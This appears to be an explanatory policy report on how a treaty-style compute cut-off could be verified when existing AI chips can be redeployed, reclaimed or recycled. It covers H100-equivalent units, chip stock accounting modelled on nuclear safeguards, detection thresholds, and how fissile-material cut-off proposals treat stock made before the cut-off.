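# Verifying a Compute Cut-off When Existing AI Chips Can Be Reused

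## What a compute cut-off limits, and why existing chips matter

A compute cut-off is an agreed date or level after which the parties add no more AI computing power ("compute"), or use none above a set scale. It is one of several proposals for slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. It relies on the fact that building such a system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than ideas. No agreement of this kind is in force, so any claim about how one would perform is a proposal or an estimate. Much depends on the existing stock of AI chips, because they can still be used after production stops. This stock includes every AI chip made before the cut-off takes effect, whether it is running, stored, broken or written off.

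### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer repeatedly multiplies and adds when it runs the model. An AI chip can do thousands of these operations at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training is the long computation that adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most AI chips can do both, so an inspector cannot tell what a chip is used for just by knowing where it is.

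One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. People use the term for two different quantities, which causes a good deal of confusion. The capacity of a chip is a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The size of a training run is a total, in plain FLOP. A pump has a rate in litres per minute and a reservoir has a volume in litres, and the relation here is the same:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

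The most detailed draft treaty in this field comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and would ban runs above 10²⁴. An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the field's yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve half their peak speed, the arithmetic gives these times:

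| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 56 hours |

A small set of chips can therefore reach any compute total, given enough time. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored facility, so that a prohibited run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be worth attempting. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

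### Three forms of cut-off

A halt to new chip production is probably the easiest form to police because, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, call for a narrower halt, in which factories would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models for perhaps ten years and make inference-only chips instead. A production halt alone would leave owners free to use their existing chips as before. They could train on them at any scale, sell them abroad, or connect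 several old clusters into one larger than any that existed on the day of the cut-off. The same gap has long troubled talks on a fissile-material cut-off for nuclear weapons.

A cap on capacity held would limit the total FLOP/s a party has. It is the least developed of the forms. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories; production caps appear in two of the eight, and a ceiling on total capacity is not one of the categories. A cap on capacity would slow a party down, but its existing chips could still run any job for any length of time. A party with 100,000 H100s that never added more could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at half speed, more than 1,500 times the total that the MIRI draft would allow in one training run.

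A cap on chip holdings also raises the question of who "holds" a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, records that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of what it owns, so a cap by owner would bind different firms than a cap by user. Because a cap counts only present holdings, an owner at the limit can add a new chip for each one it writes off, which gives it a motive to write off chips that still work.

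A limit on the size of training runs caps the total computation in each run without restricting the amount of hardware. The MIRI draft limits the training of new models to 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished model, and applies that limit to all training of models that predate the agreement. These limits are low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Owners of existing chips could still run finished models at any scale and train as many small models as they liked. But enforcing a limit on use depends on knowing where the chips are, so the draft adds tracking of chip production and the 16-chip rule.

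### The political position in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development multiplied in 2026, but by the end of November they had produced no binding international limit on compute. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined US legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common industry limits the same month. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*,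 he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he named no first limit; the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September is not legally enforceable either. The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this limits the number of chips. The closest measure to a compute restriction that month was unilateral. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote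 access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### The H100-equivalent and its two versions

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 at a stated numerical precision. Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. The speedup varies by chip design, so a treaty that didn't specify the precision would leave the number of H100-equivalents ambiguous.

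Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI instead divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and uses 16-bit speed only for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. By Epoch's measure, Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

A hypothetical chip might match the H100 at 16 bits but run twice as fast as the H100 at 8 bits. Twelve of these chips in one room would count as 12 H100-equivalents in the draft's 16-bit unit and 24 in Epoch AI's unit. The draft treats anything above 16 as a covered cluster, which its owner must declare and allow to be monitored. The twelve chips would therefore be covered under Epoch AI's unit but not under the draft's, although the draft's second test, total accelerator memory above 1,280 gigabytes, might cover them anyway. For a country with a million such chips, the two counts would differ by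 a million H100-equivalents.

The draft also expresses the unit as Total Processing Performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits (989 × 16 = 15,824). A chip that exactly doubles its speed when it drops from 16 bits to 8 gets the same score at both. A chip that more than doubles its speed scores higher at 8 bits, and the definition does not specify which score to use. The draft does have a rule for training runs, which counts operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the format actually used, whichever total is higher. The definition of the unit needs a similar rule before anyone uses it to draw up an inventory.

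It is also unclear which processors should count. Koopmanschap and Barten include only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, and prefer to use the combined capacity of any cluster that its owner could set up for AI work. The broader rule closes a loophole but adds to the hardware that must be checked.

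### Why chips already made still matter

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the world total. A thousand hidden H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days whether the world has its present 20 million or so frontier chips or ten times as many. Tracking down old chips is therefore worthwhile even if new production will soon far outnumber them, and under a production halt there would be no new chips.

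Old chips may also become more useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of AI capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for three years, a result that now takes sixteen H100s four years would take them about 54 days. The trend may not hold, and the MIRI draft would restrict AI research in order to break it. But a regime that ignores small or old clusters depends on that restriction working.

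A state could also break the agreement openly. If it had a large stock of working chips, it could start a forbidden run at once, whereas a state that had dismantled its chips and its chip industry might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues concede this but would still allow existing chips, because they want to preserve the use of present-day AI and doubt that a harsher treaty would find support. They rely on strong verification and a will to enforce the agreement. That is a lot to rely on, and it makes an accurate record of the stock more important than it would be under a treaty that destroyed the chips.

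Keeping the record accurate is difficult because chips move and retired chips can return to use. A redeployed chip is a working chip that has gone to a new site, owner, user or network. If a cloud company sells 500 H100s to a university that installs them in another city, total capacity stays the same but the recorded location is wrong. A reclaimed chip is a broken or written-off chip that someone has restored to working order. For example, after an insurer pays out on a flooded server, a repair shop might dry it, replace the power supply and get its eight chips running, adding capacity that the record shows as lost. A recycled component is a part taken from a retired chip and used again. A workshop could move an intact processor die from a cracked circuit board to a new one, producing a working accelerator that never passed through the final assembly line where inspectors would expect to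 register it.

Any regime must locate existing chips, track new ones, and monitor what owners do with them. This report covers locating and tracking, and discusses monitoring only where chips sit idle or return to service. Koopmanschap and Barten consider locating the hardest task, because hidden sites become harder to find as a violation requires less compute. They add that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search for hidden capacity is needed only at the start, when parties declare what they have. This holds for newly made chips, but an owner can also declare a chip on the first day, write it off as scrap in the second year, and have it repaired in the third. Such a chip can leave the regime even though it was neither new nor hidden when the regime began.

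## The stock account: what must add up, and how much missing compute matters

After a party declares its chips, it has to keep the list up to date, because owners go on buying, selling, moving and scrapping them. The running record of these changes is the stock account. Over any period, such as three months, it works like a warehouse ledger:

closing stock = opening stock + new chips + arrivals − departures − certified destruction

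The opening stock for the first period is the inventory the party submits when the agreement takes effect. Each later period opens with the previous period's closing stock. Arrivals are existing chips that come in from another site or country, and departures are chips that go out to one. Certified destruction is destruction that inspectors witness and record. The formula counts no other losses, so unplugging a chip or writing it off for tax purposes does not change the account.

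Inspectors then count the chips and compare the result with the books:

unaccounted difference = closing stock on the books − physical count

Suppose a country starts a quarter with 50,000 chips. Its owners install 4,000 new ones, import 1,000 used ones and export 2,500, and inspectors watch 500 being shredded. The recorded closing stock is 52,000. If inspectors find 51,800, the unaccounted difference is 200 chips. If they find 52,200, the difference is minus 200, and this surplus also needs an explanation. Either the opening inventory was incomplete or chips are entering by an unrecorded route.

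The same formula works for a single data centre, a company, a country or the world. Across all accounts, each departure should match an arrival elsewhere, so transfers cancel out and only production and destruction change the world total. Chips in transit on the closing date belong to neither site's account, so the combined accounts need a separate line for them.

### How nuclear accountants do it

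The method comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to show that nobody is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. States declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check those accounts, largely by measuring on site (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

*Deferred Verification* (2017), a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how nuclear material is accounted for. A state lists its material separately for each "material balance area", a part of its nuclear complex with its own accounts. Inspectors measure the material present and use records of production, receipts and removals to calculate how much should be there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and the unaccounted difference for chips is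 modelled on it.

Large gaps between records and measured stocks can appear without any theft. In its account of plutonium from 1944 to 2009, the United States measured 95.4 tonnes, 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied. The United Kingdom measured 21.86 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, 0.22 tonnes more than its records implied. UNIDIR expects other nuclear-armed states to have gaps at least as large. Early record-keeping was poor, and the US government traced 68% of its plutonium difference to the years before the late 1960s. Material in solution is hard to measure exactly, and material mixed into waste may be impossible to measure.

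The IAEA judges whether a gap matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and the American gap is 300 times as large.

The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a diverter would first have to extract. A yearly balance could therefore reveal a diversion too late, however accurate it was.

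A busy plant shows how measurement limits the method. Imagine that it receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and ships out 8,000 kg, and that it measures each flow with a standard error of 0.5%, or 40 kg. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is:

√(40² + 40²) ≈ 57 kg

About seven significant quantities could therefore go missing in a year and be indistinguishable from ordinary measurement error. Better instruments can reduce that error but can't eliminate it.

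### Counting chips instead of weighing material

Chips are separate objects, so this kind of error largely disappears. They leave no residue in pipes, and inspectors who disagree about a count can recount. UNIDIR makes a similar point about nuclear warheads. A state probably knows the plutonium content of each weapon to the gram, and it can count its weapons, so a declaration of the total would have no material unaccounted for. Outsiders would still have no immediate way to check the declaration, and would know only that measurement error could not explain a discrepancy.

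Serial numbers make the account more useful still, because inspectors who are 200 chips short can tell which 200 are missing and where they were last recorded. Without identifiers, inspectors know only that the total is wrong. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would give the type, quantity and location of the chips in every covered cluster, the connections between them, and their serial numbers "or other unique identifiers where available". Parties would update it at least every 90 days.

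Clerical errors can still occur. If staff misread or skip one serial number in 10,000, a stock of a million chips produces about 100 false discrepancies. Staff should be able to resolve most of these by rescanning the chips, which are still in their racks. But this takes time, and a cheat who removes 100 chips can at first blame a bad scanner. The records and the count should match exactly, so an inspectorate that gets used to dismissing small differences as noise loses much of the advantage of being able to count individual chips.

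Deliberate deception is harder to detect, because a false entry can keep the books in agreement with the physical count. If a corrupt official certifies the destruction of 1,000 working chips while a lorry takes them to another site, the books and the count both fall by 1,000, so there is no unaccounted difference even though the chips are still in use.

An owner could also hide the removal of a chip by swapping identities. They could put a working H100's label on a dead one, leave the dead one in the rack and take the working one away. The chip count and serial numbers would still match the books. A slower chip with a faster chip's label would pass the same check. To discover either swap, an inspector would have to examine more than the label, for instance by powering up the chip and testing its speed.

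Undeclared chips are missing from the opening stock and from every later count, so the account balances without them. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Baker records that an earlier version of the IAEA's system, designed mainly around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although outsiders discovered each weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under the strongest systems, and successful concealment would not appear in the record.

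Manufacturers' records offer a partial check on omissions, because manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have made and their sales should match their customers' declarations. Epoch AI has attempted a rough version of this check using public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

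A million is about 5% of the total, twice the proportional gap in the American plutonium account. The comparison makes chip accounting look a little worse than it would be under a treaty, since the researchers could not demand anyone's sales ledger and an inspectorate presumably could. But it does show that public knowledge falls far short of an inventory.

### Why the account needs both a chip count and a capacity total

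The number of chips can stay constant while computing power grows. For example, a country with 1,000,000 H100s could retire 10% of them during the year and replace them one for one with chips 2.5 times as fast. That ratio is hypothetical but close to the TPUv7's 2.3.

| | Chips | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Retired chips destroyed | −100,000 | −100,000 |
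| New chips installed | +100,000 | +250,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,000,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Actual stock if the retired chips go back into use | 1,100,000 | 1,250,000 |

A cap on the number of chips would permit all of this, even though capacity has risen by 15% with every retired chip destroyed. Under a cap on capacity, the country could replace the 100,000 old chips with only 40,000 new ones. This distinction affects the MIRI draft, which lets its governing council limit annual chip production to a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". If replacement means one new chip for each old one, rather than equal capacity, the country gains 150,000 H100-equivalents in this example.

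If the retired chips go back into use, capacity reaches 1.25 million, a quarter more than at the start. If nobody certified their destruction, the books still include them and show 1.25 million, so inspectors know to look for them. If someone obtained false certificates, the books show 1.15 million, which matches what the declared sites contain, so the account does not reveal the 100,000 H100s running elsewhere.

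Owners may well retire chips faster than this. Scher and colleagues put the usual life of an AI chip at only a few years, which suggests that owners replace more than 10% of their chips a year. With 25% retired a year and the same new chips, capacity would reach 1.375 million if the retired chips were destroyed and 1.625 million if they were not.

A capacity total alone would also miss some substitutions that a chip count would catch. Suppose 250 H100s leave a data centre and 100 of the faster chips enter it, both without a record. Each group is equivalent to 250 H100s, so the site's capacity still matches the books, but its count is 150 chips short. A chip count alone would miss the replacement of 100 of the faster chips with 100 H100s, which leaves capacity 150 H100-equivalents too low.

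Even checking both totals together can miss a swap when there are more than two kinds of chip. If a site holds chips with capacities of one, two and three H100s, someone could replace two of the two-H100 chips with a one-H100 chip and a three-H100 chip. The number of chips and the total capacity would stay the same. The account therefore needs a count for each model, with the totals serving as quick checks. It also needs a fixed conversion factor for each model. Otherwise an official could change a country's recorded stock just by revising a rating.

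### How much a missing share could compute

The example also shows how much hardware could go missing from an account. If the country retires another 100,000 H100s in the second year, and the chips retired in both years have all survived under false certificates, it has 200,000 H100-equivalents missing from its books. How much computing they could do depends on how fast they run.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic for training, it performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The 8-bit speed suits a cautious estimate, since the MIRI draft counts 8-bit operations in full. Two hundred thousand of these chips perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so:

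time to 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours

time to 10²⁷ FLOP = 10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

The MIRI draft contains a table on the same assumptions, which also gives a deadline for finding and registering clusters of each size after the agreement takes effect:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
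|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 116.9 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 730.7 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could complete a prohibited run. This applies the idea of timeliness from nuclear safeguards to computing. It fails at the top of the table, where a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish in under three hours. For a cluster that large, the 10²⁴ limit depends on inspectors knowing where it is before the agreement begins.

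These times assume that the missing chips work together in one place, with fast connections and enough power. That is a strong assumption for 200,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the site would need about 200 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. The owner might prefer to divide the chips among 200 sites of 1,000 each. Each site alone could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and all 200 could do so at once, but a single site would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷. Splitting up a hidden stock therefore does little to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it protects against runs of 10²⁷ unless techniques for training across slow connections let the sites work as one.

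### What accuracy each threshold demands

Plutonium has a significant quantity because a bomb needs a certain mass, and someone with half that mass cannot make up the shortage by waiting. With chips, waiting works. A significant quantity of compute therefore has to include a time, and the natural choice is the longest time for which chips could be missing before inspectors notice. If T is the training threshold, t that time in seconds, and r the useful speed of one H100, the number of missing H100-equivalents that matters is:

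N = T ÷ (r × t)

Parties to the MIRI draft would update their registers every 90 days (7.8 million seconds). If each update included a physical count, chips that went missing the day after one count could run for almost 90 days before the next. The table shows how many missing chips it would take to reach each threshold in 90 days, or in a year if counts were annual. The last two columns show the 90-day number as a share of a national stock of one million H100-equivalents and of a world stock of 20 million.

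| Training threshold | Missing H100-equivalents, 90 days | Missing H100-equivalents, one year | Share of 1 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 129 | 32 | 0.013% | 0.0006% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,290 | 320 | 0.13% | 0.006% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,900 | 3,200 | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 129,000 | 32,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training, and their limits span the whole range: 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in those by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. For a country with a million H100-equivalents, fairly ordinary bookkeeping would be accurate enough for a limit of 10²⁷. Even an account as loose as the American plutonium balance, with its gap of about 2.5%, would leave only 25,000 missing, well below the 129,000 that matter.

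With the same stock, a limit of 10²⁴ would require records accurate to about one chip in 8,000. The clerical error rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier would use up most of that allowance. Inspectors who check only a sample of chips would struggle to confirm that the records are this accurate. Because the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, a country with ten million H100-equivalents would need records ten times as accurate as a country with one million.

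Monthly counts would raise the allowance at 10²⁴ from 129 chips to about 390, but no practical schedule would catch 200,000 diverted chips in time, because they would need only 1.4 hours to reach 10²⁴. The account can reveal a large diversion afterwards, and the prospect of discovery may deter one, but preventing the run is up to whoever guards the chips. Inspectors also need time to investigate a discrepancy, and governments need time to respond, so the real allowance is smaller than the table suggests.

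Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and the formula gives that point for an account of known accuracy. They regard about a million chips as unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to one H100, together the chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than any of the proposed limits. Nobody suggests that they are all in one place, which would take about a gigawatt of power. But public records alone could not support even the most permissive of these limits, so a treaty would have to start from much better information.

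The thresholds now in law are less demanding because they trigger duties rather than ban anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that this figure relies on developers' own reports. The American reporting rules of 2023, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, also relied on self-reporting. Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking the reported totals in the EU, the US or the UK. A stock account would provide a crude check, since a company cannot have performed more operations than its chips could complete in the time available. This sets an upper limit on the total but cannot show how the company divided it among training runs.

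### Better algorithms reduce the allowance

The table would stay valid only if 10²⁴ operations always produced the same capability. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds each year to give the same protection, and the number of chips that can safely go missing would fall with it. With 90 days between counts, the allowance would fall from 129 H100-equivalents to 43 after one year and 14 after two. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring, so by the end of the second year its exemption would be too large.

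A high threshold only postpones the problem. If the trend held, in a little over six years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁷ now, and an account that was once accurate enough would have to become a thousand times more accurate. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A jump of that size would reduce the allowance from 129 to 18 at once. The draft would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days before the governing council had to approve the change, but an inspectorate could not make a national inventory seven times more accurate in that time.

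Faster hardware also reduces the number of chips that can go missing. If the missing chips are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the allowance of 129 H100-equivalents amounts to 51 chips. A regime that permits one-for-one replacement therefore has to detect smaller and smaller numbers of missing chips as faster ones replace the old, even if algorithms don't improve.

There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and that some researchers want the European figure raised to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would make sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models of the day. For a cut-off meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, it would permit ten times as much computation while each operation was also becoming more useful. The account would be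 easier to keep because more missing chips would fall within the allowance, but those chips could do more harm.

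## How fissile-material proposals treat stock made before a cut-off

The starting figure in a stock account is the hardest to check, because outsiders did not watch the stock build up. Diplomats have argued for three decades about how to handle this in the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. A compute cut-off would raise much the same argument about existing chips.

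### The proposed treaty and the dispute over old stock

Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. The two main kinds used in weapons are plutonium, chemically separated from spent reactor fuel, and highly enriched uranium (HEU). The isotope uranium-235 makes up more than 20% of HEU, compared with about 0.7% of natural uranium. No international agreement limits how much of either material nuclear-armed states can make for weapons.

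The UN General Assembly began work on a fissile material cut-off treaty in 1993. Two years later the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon proposed a negotiating mandate that mentioned only production. Governments accepted it on the understanding that any of them could raise past production once talks began. Talks had still not begun in 2024, when Podvig called the prospects distant (*Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*). They would take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of the 65 members can block a decision. Pakistan took over the conference's presidency in August 2026 for the last part of the year's session (Arab News, *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization*, 2026). Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* still listed the treaty among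 long-standing issues.

Existing stocks are very unequal, which explains much of the deadlock. Podvig gives these estimates for 2023, in tonnes:

| State | HEU available for weapons | Separated plutonium available for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 |
| India | – | 0.7 |
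| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 |

The first five states in the table stopped making material for weapons by the early 1990s, so a ban on new production would change little for them. Pakistan still produces it. Its four plutonium reactors could produce up to 40 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, Pakistan would need more than 900 years to match the American stock. Pakistan worries more about India, and has complained of a "serious asymmetry in fissile material stockpiles, especially in South Asia". India holds about 10 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it is reactor-grade and unlikely to go directly into weapons, but it could fuel a breeder reactor that makes plutonium suitable for weapons.

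Podvig's *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* (2016) reports from states' statements that most nuclear-armed states want the treaty to exclude existing stock. It cites American and British papers for this position, along with papers from Japan, Australia and South Africa. Canada suggested that states declare their stocks, and a group of eight countries that included Germany, Mexico and Sweden proposed dealing with stocks in a separate protocol. Brazil would exempt only the material inside weapons, while Pakistan would also exempt a reserve for keeping those weapons safe and secure. Greenpeace went furthest, drafting a treaty that would put all weapon-usable material under international control.

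Supporters of a narrow treaty argue that it would stop arsenals from growing and would open production plants to inspectors, even in states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states. They say disarmament could follow in separate deals. Opponents reply that states without nuclear weapons would lose what leverage they have, as many think they did in 1968. Both arguments seem sound, because a production ban would do some good by itself but would also preserve the present disparities.

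### What each option would require inspectors to prove

If a treaty excluded stock made before the cut-off, inspectors would have to show that nobody was making new material for weapons. They would monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants, including closed ones, follow new material through its permitted uses, and search for hidden plants. They would need to tell new material apart from old, but would not need to know how much old material existed.

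Verifying a production cut-off is difficult when the material made before it has no record. Suppose a state keeps several tonnes of uranium enriched to 20% that no inspector has ever counted. Enriching it to 90% takes less than a tenth of the work needed to start from natural uranium, so a small hidden plant could do it without diverting any declared uranium. Podvig thinks a robust inspection system should still detect such a plant, but that the uncounted stock would make this harder. If inspectors then found weapon-grade material, the state could claim it was made before the cut-off. Chemical analysis can date plutonium by the americium that builds up in it, but only back to its last purification, so old plutonium looks newly made after a state purifies it.

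Podvig proposes inspecting all civilian stock, whatever its age, even if the treaty exempts military stock. He expects little controversy because most countries already keep civilian and military stock separate. Under his proposal, unrecorded material could legally be held only in military stock.

A treaty could also cover material that a state declares excess to its military needs. Inspectors would have to prove only that this material never returned to weapons, and the state would not have to disclose its total. Russia has already converted about 500 tonnes of weapon-origin HEU into reactor fuel under an agreement with the United States, although this took almost 20 years. But each state decides for itself what is excess, and inspection can come decades after the promise. In 2016 most of the declared excess was apparently still in weapons, components or other secret forms that inspectors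 could not examine. A state can also withdraw material from voluntary inspection, as the United States did when it removed 10 tonnes of HEU from IAEA safeguards and moved it to its naval reserve.

If a treaty covered material from dismantled weapons, the owner would no longer choose how much to include. A separate arms-reduction agreement would set the number of weapons, and inspectors would have to prove that the material in them, or an agreed equivalent, was eliminated. Podvig points out that the United States and Russia could have used such a system for the 34 tonnes of plutonium that each agreed in 2010 to eliminate. They negotiated their own procedures instead, and Russia suspended its participation in 2016. This option would not cover material that no agreement has yet released.

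If a treaty covered all existing fissile material, inspectors would need proof that a state had declared all of it. They would also have to confirm the amount inside working weapons, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them examine. Brazil suggested exempting those weapons, but inspectors would still have to establish that all the material outside them had been declared, and none of the proposals that Podvig reviewed in 2016 explained how.

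### Deferred verification, step by step

UNIDIR's 2017 study, which Podvig wrote with Joseph Rodgers, offers a way to cover material in weapons without inspecting the weapons. It divides a state's nuclear complex into an open segment, where inspectors can work, and a closed segment, where they can't. Inspectors check material from the closed segment only when it leaves that segment.

A state with about 100 tonnes of plutonium, for example, might declare on the first day that exactly 40 tonnes are in the closed segment, which holds weapons and components of known content. It would declare the other 60 tonnes, which include waste, as a best estimate. It would not have to reveal how many weapons it has or where they are.

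Inspectors then draw up a material balance for the open segment and look there for anything undeclared. All production plants must be in this segment. The state can use the 40 tonnes as it likes, including to make new weapons, but it can never add to them. Inspectors may need limited access to the closed segment to confirm that it has no production equipment, which they can do without measuring any plutonium.

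Suppose that after ten years the state retires some weapons and releases 15 tonnes. It first converts the plutonium into a form that reveals nothing about weapon design, and can blend in other plutonium to disguise the original composition. Inspectors measure what comes out and reduce the closed balance to 25 tonnes. At any time:

closed balance = opening declaration − all measured removals

The final check comes when the state has eliminated its last weapon. The removals should total 40 tonnes, and inspectors can enter the former closed segment to confirm that it is empty. If the state had really started with 41 tonnes, either the removals would total 41 or a tonne would still be there.

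A false declaration could therefore go undetected for a long time. UNIDIR sees little reason for a state to overstate its closed stock but treats understatement as a serious concern. The first defence is the open segment's balance, since production records should show roughly how much plutonium must be outside that segment. But an error of 2.5%, similar to the American one, would be 2.5 tonnes in this example, enough to conceal the missing tonne, which amounts to 125 significant quantities.

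The study argues that understatement would bring no particular benefit, because inspectors would find the extra material at the end. I find this less convincing than the rest of the scheme because it assumes that the state completes disarmament and keeps the extra tonne inside the closed segment. A state that meant to stop halfway would never face the final check. The study also concedes that states would have an incentive to put as much material as possible into the closed segment before declaring it. It suggests an amnesty for states that correct earlier false declarations, perhaps those of a previous government.

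### Reconstructing past production

To check the open segment, inspectors must work out how much material a state made before inspections began. They start with operating records, then compare them with physical traces at the old plants, a step specialists call nuclear archaeology.

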